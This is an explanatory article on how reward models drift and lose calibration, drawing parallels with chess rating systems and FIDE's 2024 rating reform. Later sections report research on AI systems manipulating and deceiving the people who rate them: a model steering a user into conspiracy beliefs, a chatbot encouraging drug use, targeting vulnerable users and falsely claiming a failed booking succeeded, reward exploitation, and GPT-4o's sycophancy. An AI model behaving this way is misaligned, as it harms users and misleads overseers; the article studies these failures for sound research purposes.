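The log loss already bounds the effect of a single comparison, because the error S − p is always between −1 and 1, but it doesn't bound the combined effect of 500 comparisons from one rater. A team could cap each weight's movement at 0.2 a week, but a real change of 1.0 would then take five weeks to learn. It could instead follow Elo-MMR and estimate each rater's preference first, then limit how far any one rater can pull the average. This stops one extreme rater from dominating, but it also reduces the influence of a minority whose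 preferences are real and unusual.

Before speeding up learning, a team should check how many raters account for the unexpected result. Suppose a model predicts that raters will choose the shorter answer half the time, and in one week they choose it in 280 of 500 comparisons. Z is then 2.7, well above Glicko-boost's threshold. But if ten raters made 50 comparisons each and one of them chose the shorter answer every time, the other nine chose it in 230 of 450, and Z without that one rater is 0.5.

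If the surprise remains after this check, the team can ask other raters to judge the stored pairs again. As in the earlier diagnostic example, about 500 repeated choices are enough to show a shift of 6 percentage points. A team that collects 500 comparisons a week would need a full week to label them, and the policy may still be training on outdated scores during that time. A team that can't wait could pause policy training on the affected prompts. If the repeated choices confirm the change, the team should add a single burst of variance starting on the date the change began, then return to the normal drift variance. Leaving the volatility high would make the scores noisier in every later week.

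## Keep scores comparable across time and groups

A score of 1.5 from this month's reward model may not mean the same as a 1.5 from last month's, even if the team has carefully set how fast scores move. Chess ratings from different years have the same problem. It arises in both cases because comparisons measure only differences.

### What results can't determine

Add the same constant c to every rating, and the gap between any two players stays the same:

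(θ_A + c) − (θ_B + c) = θ_A − θ_B

The chance that A beats B depends only on that gap, so no prediction changes and c cannot be inferred from the results. FIDE's current rating regulations (2023) describe the rating scale as "an arbitrary one".

A rating of 2700, whether in 1990 or today, measures a player's lead over other players of the same year. Players whose careers overlap link the two years, but comparing the ratings still requires an assumption about how those players changed in between. The random-walk models described earlier assume that players on average neither improve nor decline. Suppose instead that every player, newcomers included, became 5 points stronger each year for 20 years. Game results would be the same as if nobody had improved, so a 2700 player at the end would be 100 points stronger than one at the start.

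### How a pool gains and loses points

When two players have the same K-factor, an Elo game only moves points from one to the other, so the average rating of a closed pool never changes. Inflation or deflation has to come from players entering and leaving, or from unequal K-factors.

Suppose ten equally strong, established players are all rated 1600. An eleventh player of the same strength joins, and they all play one another until their ratings level out.

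| The newcomer's first rating | K-factors | Where the ratings settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 | Equal | 1564 |
| 1200 | Newcomer's is double | 1581 |
| 2000 | Equal | 1636 |

In the first row, each established player loses 36 points without playing any worse. If the newcomer then retires, they take 364 more points than they brought, and the other ten stay at 1564. A player who declines before retiring instead leaves points behind for the others.

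Improving players cause deflation even if their first ratings are right. FIDE gives most players under 18 a K of 40, compared with 20 for most adults, so a junior who beats an adult gains twice what the adult loses. But when two juniors both improve by 200 points while playing each other, they just trade points, so their average rating stays the same. According to a comment quoted in Sonas's supplemental report *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2023), Chess Scotland adds points to a junior's rating before calculating the opponent's expected score, so two equally rated juniors who draw both gain points.

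Deflation harms predictions only when it lowers some ratings more than others. It usually starts with the players who meet newcomers and spreads slowly to everyone else, so in the meantime it distorts the gaps between ratings as well as their level.

### FIDE's 2024 reform

Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, found large distortions of this kind. The final report of *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) shows that, over five years of games, 200-point favourites should have scored 76% but scored only 68%, which corresponds to a gap of about 130 points. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated about 1000 performed like players rated 1144, and players rated about 2000 performed like players rated 1731. Sonas concluded that ratings between 1000 and 2000 were too spread out, and that real differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the ratings implied.

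Noisy ratings also make favourites score less than predicted, but noise explains little of this shortfall. From 2020 to 2023, 14% of games had a rating gap of at least 412 points. If gaps are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 280 points. By the earlier formula, luck gives each rating a standard deviation of 42 points at K = 20 and 59 at K = 40. That would make true gaps 4% to 9% smaller than rated ones, not 40%.

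Sonas blames the formula that sets players' first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points. The formula had rated the first group too low and the second too high, and these errors roughly cancelled out across the pool until far more newcomers started near the bottom.

The evidence that ratings fell across the whole list is weaker. Sonas points out that the number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 from 2010 onwards, while the number of lower-rated players grew enormously. This indicates deflation only if a larger pool should have produced more players above 2200. The finding about favourites doesn't depend on that assumption, because it compares predictions with results.

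FIDE approved the changes in December 2023, and they took effect on 1 March 2024. Every player rated below 2000 received a one-off increase of

0.40 × (2000 − rating)

so a 1000 became 1400, a 1500 became 1700 and a 1900 became 1940. This is the same as multiplying each rating by 0.6 and adding 800. Multiplying by 0.6 fixes the scale, and results can test it: a 200-point gap becomes 120 points, which predicts a score of 67%, close to the observed 68%. The 800 keeps a rating of 2000 where it was, and for games among players below 2000 any other constant would predict equally well. Chess.com's article *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* put the number of players affected at about 350,000.

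FIDE also raised the rating floor from 1000 to 1400 and began adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 when it calculates a first rating. These draws work like the imaginary games in Whole-History Rating. For example, a newcomer might score 1 out of 5 against opponents who average 1500. Without the draws, the newcomer's rating would be 1260, because FIDE's table converts a 20% score into a deficit of 240 points. With them, the opponents average 1586 and the score is 2 out of 7, which gives a rating of 1428.

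Finally, FIDE restored a rule that counts any gap above 400 points as 400, so that a favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%.

Sonas tested the package by recalculating ratings as if it had taken effect in January 2022, then checking them against the games that followed. The package closed about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. A milder version with a floor of 1200 closed about one-third. Sonas had estimated that the full adjustment would add 70 million points to a pool that had lost 110 million.

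### What has happened since

FIDE does not appear to have published an evaluation of the reform, and most of the public evidence comes from the chess coach Vlad Ghita. *FIDE rating changes*, on his blog vladchess, compares the rating lists of March and October 2024. The average rating rose by 2 points among the youngest players, but fell by 3 in the middle age group and by 7 among players over 38. The 28,529 newcomers averaged 1571. Newcomers over a similar period in 2023 had averaged 1331, which the adjustment formula converts to 1599. After that adjustment, first ratings seemed to be slightly lower than before instead of higher. Ghita calls the method "a bit hand-wavy". Different people joined in the two periods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new formula.

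*FIDE Ratings Revisited*, a later post on vladchess, found that the average rating fell by about 1 point a month up to June 2025. Ghita reads this as continuing deflation, but the roughly 3,500 new players joining each month could also explain it. If 3,500 players rated 140 points below average join a list of 500,000, the average falls by about 1 point even if nobody's rating changes. Repeating Sonas's original test would be more informative, because it would show whether favourites now score what their ratings predict.

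The new floor also caused an administrative error. Players who fall below 1400 become unrated until they qualify again, and FIDE's *Recent changes in rating calculations* (2025) explains that the process for returning them to the list didn't work properly. FIDE had to reprocess the affected results, which also slightly changed some opponents' ratings. In October 2025, FIDE exempted players rated 2650 or higher from the 400-point rule, as Chess.com reported in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. At K = 10, one of these players now gains 0.2 points instead of 0.8 for beating someone rated 600 points lower.

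### Pools that seldom meet

If two groups of players never play each other, each group's ratings have their own arbitrary constant. We could add 300 points to everyone in one group without changing the prediction for any game played so far. The ratings can therefore order players well within each group but be useless for comparing players across groups.

A few games between the groups are enough to estimate the offset, but not precisely. An even game supplies 0.25 units of information, so m games leave a standard error of about 347/√m points:

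| Games between the groups | Standard error of the offset |
|---|---|
| 20 | 78 points |
| 100 | 35 points |
| 900 | 12 points |

The real error is larger if the same few players play all the games, because errors in their own ratings don't average out.

National chess federations are partly isolated in this way. *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, an article by Ghita that promotes his book, reports that more than 80% of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation. Ghita used about 200,000 games between federations to estimate every federation's offset jointly, giving more weight to games between evenly matched players. Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings, and Swiss players 64 points below. A Vietnamese player should therefore score about 72% against a Swiss player with the same rating. But only some players compete abroad,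 and if they are mostly fast-improving juniors, the offset describes them better than it describes the players who stay at home.

In professional *League of Legends*, teams from different regions meet mainly at two tournaments a year. *PandaSkill* gives each region a rating that its players share, in addition to their individual ratings. When a Korean team plays a European one, the system adds each player's individual rating to their region's rating, using a cautious estimate of the individual rating that is lower for players with few games. It calculates an update for each of the ten players, subtracts their individual ratings again, and averages the five results for each region to get new ratings for Korea and Europe. When a player moves to another region, the system resets the uncertainty of their individual rating to a newcomer's level, since success in one league may not carry over to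 another.

De Bois and colleagues also found that regional ratings improved the calibration of forecasts for games between regions. The average difference between predicted and actual win rates fell from 7.6 to 5.5 percentage points when individual ratings came from match results, and from 4.0 to 3.3 when they came from performance scores.

They also asked experts to choose the better player in 300 random pairs per survey. Across four regional surveys and one global survey, the full system agreed with the majority 81% of the time and with unanimous verdicts 89% of the time. Adding regional ratings to the version based on performance scores clearly improved agreement in the global survey. The experts were odds traders at PandaScore, the company that developed the system, and had presumably followed the same tournaments, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about the offsets. Also,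 only the best teams qualify for those tournaments, so if Korea's top teams are much stronger than Europe's but its weaker teams are not, a single regional rating will overrate the weaker Korean teams.

### Every prompt is a separate pool

In a preference dataset, responses to different prompts never meet. If c(x) is any function of the prompt alone, then

[r(x,a) + c(x)] − [r(x,a′) + c(x)] = r(x,a) − r(x,a′)

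A dataset with 50,000 prompts therefore leaves 50,000 constants undetermined. Sharing weights across prompts doesn't solve this. In a linear reward head, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, has the same value for both responses and drops out of the comparison. The log loss has zero gradient with respect to that feature's weight, so the weight stays at its random starting value unless regularisation shrinks it. Two training runs can therefore produce models that make the same prediction for every comparison but give high scores to different prompts.

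c(x) doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. It doesn't change the ideal policy from the KL-penalised objective either, because that policy rescales the probabilities for each prompt and c(x) cancels out. Stretching the reward scale does change the policy. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 1.15 and a β of 0.1 multiplied the odds of the preferred response by about 100,000. If the reward model exaggerated gaps as much as FIDE's ratings did for 200-point favourites, the gap would be 1.77 and the multiplier about 48 million.

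Any use of the absolute score is unsafe, including comparing average rewards across model versions and setting fixed thresholds for accepting responses. Suppose a team keeps only responses that score above 1.0, and scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% pass. The team then retrains the reward model, and the new version predicts every comparison as before but adds 0.8 to every score. About 42% of the same responses now pass, although none has improved.

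Raising the threshold to 1.8 corrects this only if the shift is the same for every prompt. If the new model adds 1.6 on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, the average shift is still 0.8, but the higher threshold accepts too many responses on some prompts and too few on others:

| Change in scores | Pass at 1.0 | Pass at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 4% |
| +0.8 on every prompt | 42% | 16% |
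| +1.6 on half of the prompts | 73% on those, 16% on the rest | 42% on those, 4% on the rest |

### References, centring and bridges

The three simplest remedies follow from the algebra. No experiment appears to have compared them on successive reward models.

The first is to keep a few frozen reference responses for each prompt, score them with every new model, and report

r(x,y) − average score of the references for x

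Both terms contain c(x), so it cancels. If the old model gives a response 1.4 and its references 0.5, and the new model gives them 2.2 and 1.3, the adjusted score is 0.9 both times. With a single reference, an adjusted score of 0.9 means the model predicts that 71% of raters would prefer the response to the reference. A threshold on this scale keeps that meaning after retraining. The team can save a copy of an old policy and use it to generate references for new prompts.

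References become less informative as the policy improves. When new responses beat them 98% of the time, each comparison provides about a thirteenth as much information as an even one. The team then needs newer references, and should compare them with the old set before retiring it. Using 200 even comparisons to link the new scores to the old ones adds a standard error of 0.14 per changeover, which accumulates to 0.28 after four changeovers.

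Centring by prompt takes less work. The team samples several responses from the current policy and subtracts their average score, which also removes c(x). But the average changes as the policy changes. If every response improves by 0.5, centred scores stay the same, while scores measured against frozen references rise by 0.5. Centring also makes the best of several bad answers look good. It works well for ranking responses within a training batch, but not for tracking progress or deciding whether a response is acceptable.

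Suppose one vendor's raters compared old responses only with each other, and a second vendor's raters did the same with new responses. Scores within each set could be accurate, as ratings within a domestic league can be, but the reward model would have to extrapolate the gap between the sets from features they share. Bridging comparisons, which pair old and new responses to the same prompts, measure that gap directly. With 100 such comparisons between evenly matched responses, the estimated average gap has a standard error of 0.2.

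Raters from both vendors should judge these pairs. If only one group does, its taste alone determines the link. If both do, the team can also see where the two groups' preferences differ. At least some of the shared pairs must compare an old response with a new one, because pairs of two old or two new responses connect the raters but leave the responses in separate pools. Even with good bridges, c(x) remains unknown, so a team that needs absolute scores still needs references.

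A team can also use frozen responses to translate old scores when it replaces a reward model. Chess federations face a similar task when they merge rating lists. FIDE (2025) reported that the Swiss federation planned to end its national ratings and convert them into FIDE ratings for players who had no FIDE rating. Players with both ratings can link the two scales. For reward models, the team would score the same responses with both versions and compare the scores prompt by prompt, since a single conversion formula would not account for differences in c(x) between prompts.

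### Anchors for models that predict disagreement

Some newer reward models predict how much people will disagree about a response as well as how good it is on average. These models have a second identification problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address. In a Gaussian reward model, each response has a mean r and a standard deviation s, and

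P(1 beats 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to both means changes nothing, as before. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes nothing either, a freedom that the Bradley-Terry model removes by setting its noise scale to 1.

Fang and colleagues add two labels for individual responses, which say whether the response is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. If the probabilities of passing are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

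s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 31% chance of passing the second. Then z₁ is 1.0 and z₂ is −0.5, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, s and r. Both are 0.67. The paper discusses one constant shared by all scores, but because the same thresholds apply to every prompt, the labels also determine c(x).

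In the experiments, the labels came from AI models instead of people. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an anchored 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the Gaussian model without anchors and 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2% and the Bradley-Terry model 59.3%. On the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, the anchored model beat both alternatives on both benchmarks. In a separate test with a 1-billion-parameter model, half of the anchor labels kept most of the benefit.

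These gains don't show how much fixing the scale matters by itself, because the anchored models learned from a strong AI judge's opinions of individual responses and the baselines did not. A Bradley-Terry model given the same labels would have been a fairer comparison. One version of the method also takes its labels from another reward model. If that model learned only from pairwise comparisons, its scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and so will the labels.

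### When the judges of the anchor drift

A finished chess program is a true anchor because its strength doesn't change. A frozen response is less dependable because, although its text stays the same, its score depends on raters whose tastes may change. Setting its score to zero fixes the origin of the scale but doesn't stop preferences from changing.

Suppose the reference for a prompt is a long answer, and a short answer scores 0.9 above it in spring and 1.5 above it in autumn. Raters may have come to like the short answer more or the long one less, and comparisons can't show which. Since neither text changed, the wider gap points to a change in the raters or sampling error. Several references in different styles make such changes easier to interpret. If the long references all fall relative to the short ones, raters probably now care less about length or detail.

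Threshold labels from people can drift as raters' standards change, a problem that pairwise comparisons avoid. Chatbot Arena's voters increasingly judged both answers to be bad, yet picked the stronger model about as often as before. In threshold labels, that growing harshness would look like a fall in the quality of every response. If raters' standards rise by 0.3 and the team leaves τ₁ and τ₂ unchanged, every estimated mean falls by 0.3.

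A team that uses threshold labels should therefore have raters relabel a sample of frozen responses before each retraining, along with the stored pairs it already uses to check for drift. If the pass rate on the frozen responses falls but raters' choices between them stay the same, the team can move its thresholds to match and leave the reward gaps unchanged.

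## Check whether the model is changing the judgments it learns from

The methods described so far assume that the reward model measures raters' preferences without changing them. Rating systems assume the same about players. In the random-walk model, a player's strength changes between games by a random amount that doesn't depend on their rating. The model also takes the schedule as given, so its estimates don't account for a player's decision to stop for the day or enter a weak tournament.

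### Ratings that affect the games

Online chess strains these assumptions because ratings decide who plays whom. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* explains that Lichess and other sites pair random opponents who appear to be of similar ability. Games between evenly matched players carry the most information, so this mostly helps, although uneven pairings can put players in the wrong order. This feedback also tends to correct rating errors, because an overrated player meets opponents who are too strong, loses, and drops back.

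Players respond to their own ratings too. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, studied 133 million games on the Free Internet Chess Server, which uses Glicko and displays each player's best past rating. Players close to a personal best scored about 1 percentage point more than the trend predicted, equivalent to about 7 rating points. After setting a new best, 26% of players stopped for at least an hour, compared with 22% of those who had just fallen short.

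A new peak rating usually includes some luck, so a player who stops there stays overrated during the break. But among those who stopped, the typical break was only about an hour longer after a new peak (816 minutes, compared with 752), so this does little harm to the ratings. Anderson and Green also modelled how a nearby peak might affect players' choice of opponents, and found no support in the data for such an effect.

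Players can gain rating points by choosing their opponents when the rating formula is inaccurate for certain games. Sonas examined 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 faced opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%, but FIDE's 400-point rule capped their expected score at 92%. In Friedel (2025), *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Sonas calculates that a typical result of 12.5 out of 13 would have raised such a player's rating by 5 points under the cap. Without the cap, which FIDE removed for about 70 top grandmasters, the same result lowers the rating by 5 points.

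Hikaru Nakamura had gained nine points from 11 wins over much weaker players the month before. According to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), he was only trying to complete the 40 games he needed to qualify for a tournament. The new rule also affects behaviour by discouraging elite players from entering open events, which supply some of the few games that connect the top of the rating list with the rest.

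In all these cases, ratings mainly affect which games take place, and the results still depend on how well people play. Reward modelling has two stronger feedback loops, one that changes the responses raters compare and one that changes the raters themselves.

### When the policy outruns its comparisons

Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so its responses become less like the ones raters compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the reward model's accuracy on the old responses doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new ones. Errors also stop averaging out, because training favours the responses that the reward model overrates.

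Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error to each score. A team samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and errors both follow normal curves, the chosen response will be this far above average:

| Standard deviation of the error | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
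| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

If the policy moves from familiar responses, where the reward model's errors are small, to unfamiliar ones, where they are large, the score can double while true quality halves. This is called reward over-optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with the early study of it in 2023. They used a stronger reward model as the standard of true quality and found that optimising against a weaker one could eventually make responses worse, both with reinforcement learning and when picking the best of several samples. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite later work that found a similar problem in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO.

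Over-optimisation can look like a change in taste. Suppose raters have only compared answers of up to 400 words, and the reward model has correctly learned that each extra hundred words adds 0.4 to an answer's score. But beyond 400 words, each extra hundred should lower the score by 0.4. The model scores a 1,000-word answer 2.4 above a 400-word one and predicts that 92% of raters will choose it, but only 8% do.

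A filter would lower the weight on length as if raters had turned against it, even for short answers, where the old weight was right. Discounting the old comparisons would make this worse. The model instead needs a length term that lets reward rise and then fall as answers get longer, fitted to old and new comparisons together.

### Fresh comparisons in rounds

The usual remedy is to work in rounds. In each round, raters compare the latest policy's responses, then the team refits the reward model and trains the policy again. Bai and colleagues' weekly updates were an early example. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the practice over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters to judge responses to 1,000 prompts per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models it trained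 on had 70 million.

After one round, the judge's average score for the policy turned negative once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. Once that policy had learned to exploit the reward model, it did not recover, and its average score was zero or below in the last two rounds. Restarting was safer, but it discards what the policy had learned.

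Wolf and colleagues found that training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds beat training it on the newest alone. This is only weak evidence against discounting older comparisons, because by the fourth round the combined dataset was four times as large. When they kept the size constant by sampling from every round, the advantage was slight. Their simulated judge's preferences also never changed, so the old labels couldn't go out of date. Human raters' preferences can change, but the old responses are still worth keeping. A team can have current raters relabel a sample of them, which keeps the coverage and updates the judgments.

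Two newer methods adapt the reward model between rounds of human labelling. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's internal activations, which differ between normal responses and ones that exploit the reward. In one example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's new responses into good and bad, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model further on the rest. These methods may keep the scores useful for longer, but they add no new human judgments, so they can't detect that raters have changed. In the second method, a response with a clear but wrong score could also still be used for training.

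### When responses change the raters

People who read a policy's answers every day may come to like its style or adopt its opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting each of an AI's actions change both the world and the person judging it. The person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines the reward for each action, so the same action can earn different rewards before and after the person changes.

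In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the first theory and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, so he scores each later one +100. An AI that maximises the total of these scores will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Doing nothing would return him to his original views, so the AI never stops.

Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but not someone faced with clickbait, which is rewarding at once and erodes trust later. In that case, an AI that plans further ahead does better. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general, and compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

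| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Making people easier to please can pay off |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Old preferences become locked in |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
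| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as the AI leaves the path of their preferences unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The AI is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

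Even fixing the target at the start doesn't rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he regrets it. Regular retraining may not help either, because someone the AI has already changed may ask for more of the same.

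Choosing a discount factor also means choosing whose judgment counts. Son and colleagues place NS-DPO closest to the privileged and initial objectives. NS-DPO treats the latest preferences in the data as the right ones, but people's preferences may have changed by the time they use the finished model. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human feedback to the final objective, because raters judge a response after reading all of it. A response that persuades raters as they read therefore gets credit for persuading them.

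### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, to agree with extreme political views, and to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

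One test came closer to changing what people want. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues had set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience, and those users then gave the chatbot's later messages higher ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

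In the therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the total. It recognised them from background details and behaved normally with everyone else. Average ratings would barely reveal this, because a rise in approval from 50% to 90% among that 2% would raise overall approval by only 0.8 percentage points. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Filtering the training conversations with another AI model helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

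These experiments show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a weakness in the people giving feedback. They don't show how common such weaknesses are, or how quickly real people's preferences change, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react.

A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

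Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to catching this problem.

Paid raters have similar leanings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Policy training can amplify even a slight leaning, as in the earlier example of raters under strain.

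The flattering answers may have appealed to tastes people already had, so none of this proves that users' preferences changed. But if reading flattery makes people want more of it, a small initial preference for it is enough to start the feedback loop.

### Faster tracking can make it worse

Suppose people who have never used a policy put a weight of 0.2 on flattery, so that 55% of them choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers. The policy flatters in proportion to the reward model's weight, and reading its answers changes the raters:

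raters' weight = 0.2 + 0.8 × reward model's weight

The reward model starts at 0.2. Each month, the team measures its raters' current weight and moves the model part of the way towards it. After 12 months, the results are:

| Share of the gap closed each month | Reward model's weight | Raters' weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
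| 90% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The fastest tracker matches its raters almost perfectly, but it has also moved them furthest from where they started, because it treats every change the policy causes as new information about what people want. A slower tracker takes longer, but any model in this example that keeps updating eventually reaches a weight of 1.0, five times the original.

The tuning methods described earlier would choose the fastest tracker, because it predicts next month's choices best. The slow tracker's errors also stay in the same direction, which normally means the drift variance is set too low.

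The influence strength of 0.8 is invented, and the outcome depends heavily on it. At 0.2, the weight would level off at 0.25 and the loop would hardly matter. A team therefore needs to measure the influence before deciding how much to worry about the loop.

### The case for following the change

Refusing to update can also harm people. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had at the outset, when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them. Therapy and teaching are supposed to change people, and a reward model that ignored every change caused by the AI would treat successful therapy or teaching as an error. People also change their minds because they learn something, like the participant described earlier whose chatbot had given out-of-date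 advice.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical model can describe good and bad influence. If we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with something he would benefit from learning to like, the numbers can stay the same, but we would judge the influence to be good. Comparisons can therefore show that exposure to the AI changed people's choices, but not whether the change was legitimate.

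This is a strong argument against freezing the reward model, but it doesn't justify updating automatically. An automatic update follows any change in people's judgments, whether it came from persuasion or learning. The team has to find out where a change came from before deciding whether to follow it.

### Telling the loops apart

The first check is to have current raters label old pairs of responses again, as in the earlier test for drift. If the reward model's predictions are wrong only on new responses, the policy is probably producing responses unlike those in the comparisons the reward model learned from. If the raters' answers to the old pairs have changed, the team needs to find out whether the policy caused the change.

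For that, it can have people who have seen little of the policy's output judge the new responses, and compare their choices with those of regular raters. It should also give both groups the old pairs:

| Old pairs, compared with the original labels | Low-exposure and regular raters | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Agree | The new responses are unfamiliar to the reward model | Collect more comparisons of them and keep the old data |
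| Changed | Agree | Tastes changed for some other reason | Update the reward model |
| Changed | Disagree | Exposure may have changed the regular raters | Investigate before updating |
| Unchanged | Disagree on new responses only | Exposure may affect how people judge the new style | Investigate before updating |

Agreement is reassuring only if the low-exposure group is unexposed outside work too. Disagreement can also have causes other than the policy's influence. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people can read a word such as "helpful" differently and still answer consistently. Long-serving raters may take it to mean "thorough" while newcomers take it to mean "kind", even though the policy hasn't changed what either group wants.

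Random assignment deals with most of these problems. The team can randomly split new raters into two groups, show one group the current policy's responses and the other responses from a saved older policy for a month, and then have both groups judge the same pairs. If their judgments differ by more than chance allows, the difference in exposure is the likely cause. To separate learning from persuasion, the team could also give some raters in the older-policy group the relevant facts, plainly stated. If their judgments shift in the same direction as those of the current-policy group, information probably explains at least part of the change.

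The number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons. Suppose each group makes 500 choices, and the exposed group picks the flattering answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group. If each group has 20 raters, and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 percentage points, so the result could be chance. With 100 raters per group making five choices each, the standard error falls to 3.7 points, and the same difference is hard to explain by chance.

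Teams seldom have the records to check this afterwards. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often have timestamps but usually lack a record of what raters had seen before. A log of which policy versions each rater has read, and how much of each, would be enough to start with.

The third check is to choose a share of the comparisons at random. Many labelling systems use the current reward model to pick the most informative pairs, so a change in the model changes which pairs raters see. For the random share, the team draws prompts at random from a fixed list, responses from both the current policy and a saved one, and raters from the whole pool. The reward model then does not affect which comparisons are in this share. A team that collects 500 comparisons a week and sets aside 10% for this will have 400 after eight weeks, enough to estimate a choice rate with a standard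 error of 2.5 percentage points.

If the checks suggest influence, the team can fit the reward model twice, once to all raters and once to those with little exposure, and compare the two versions on the same pairs. If the two weight flattery differently, for example, the team can train the policy using the low-exposure weight for flattery while the other weights continue to update. This favors the judgment of less-exposed raters, so the team should revisit the choice if there is evidence that the exposed raters changed for good reasons.

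## Test on later comparisons

A discount factor or a drift variance is useful only if it helps a reward model predict choices that raters have not yet made. Rating researchers test new systems by replaying old matches in date order and having each system predict every match before updating on the result. A team can test a reward model the same way.

### Forecast first, then learn

Thorrez's *EsportsBench*, a benchmark of rating systems for professional video games, divides match history into rating periods and treats all the matches in a period as simultaneous. The system predicts every match in a period from its ratings at the end of the previous one, and updates those ratings with the results only after it has made all the predictions.

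Thorrez tunes settings such as K with the same kind of replay that can tune a drift variance, so the tuning needs no separate validation set. The settings that score best will look slightly too good on the years used to choose them, because they scored best partly by luck. Thorrez therefore holds out the most recent year for the final score. During that year the ratings keep updating, but the settings stay fixed.

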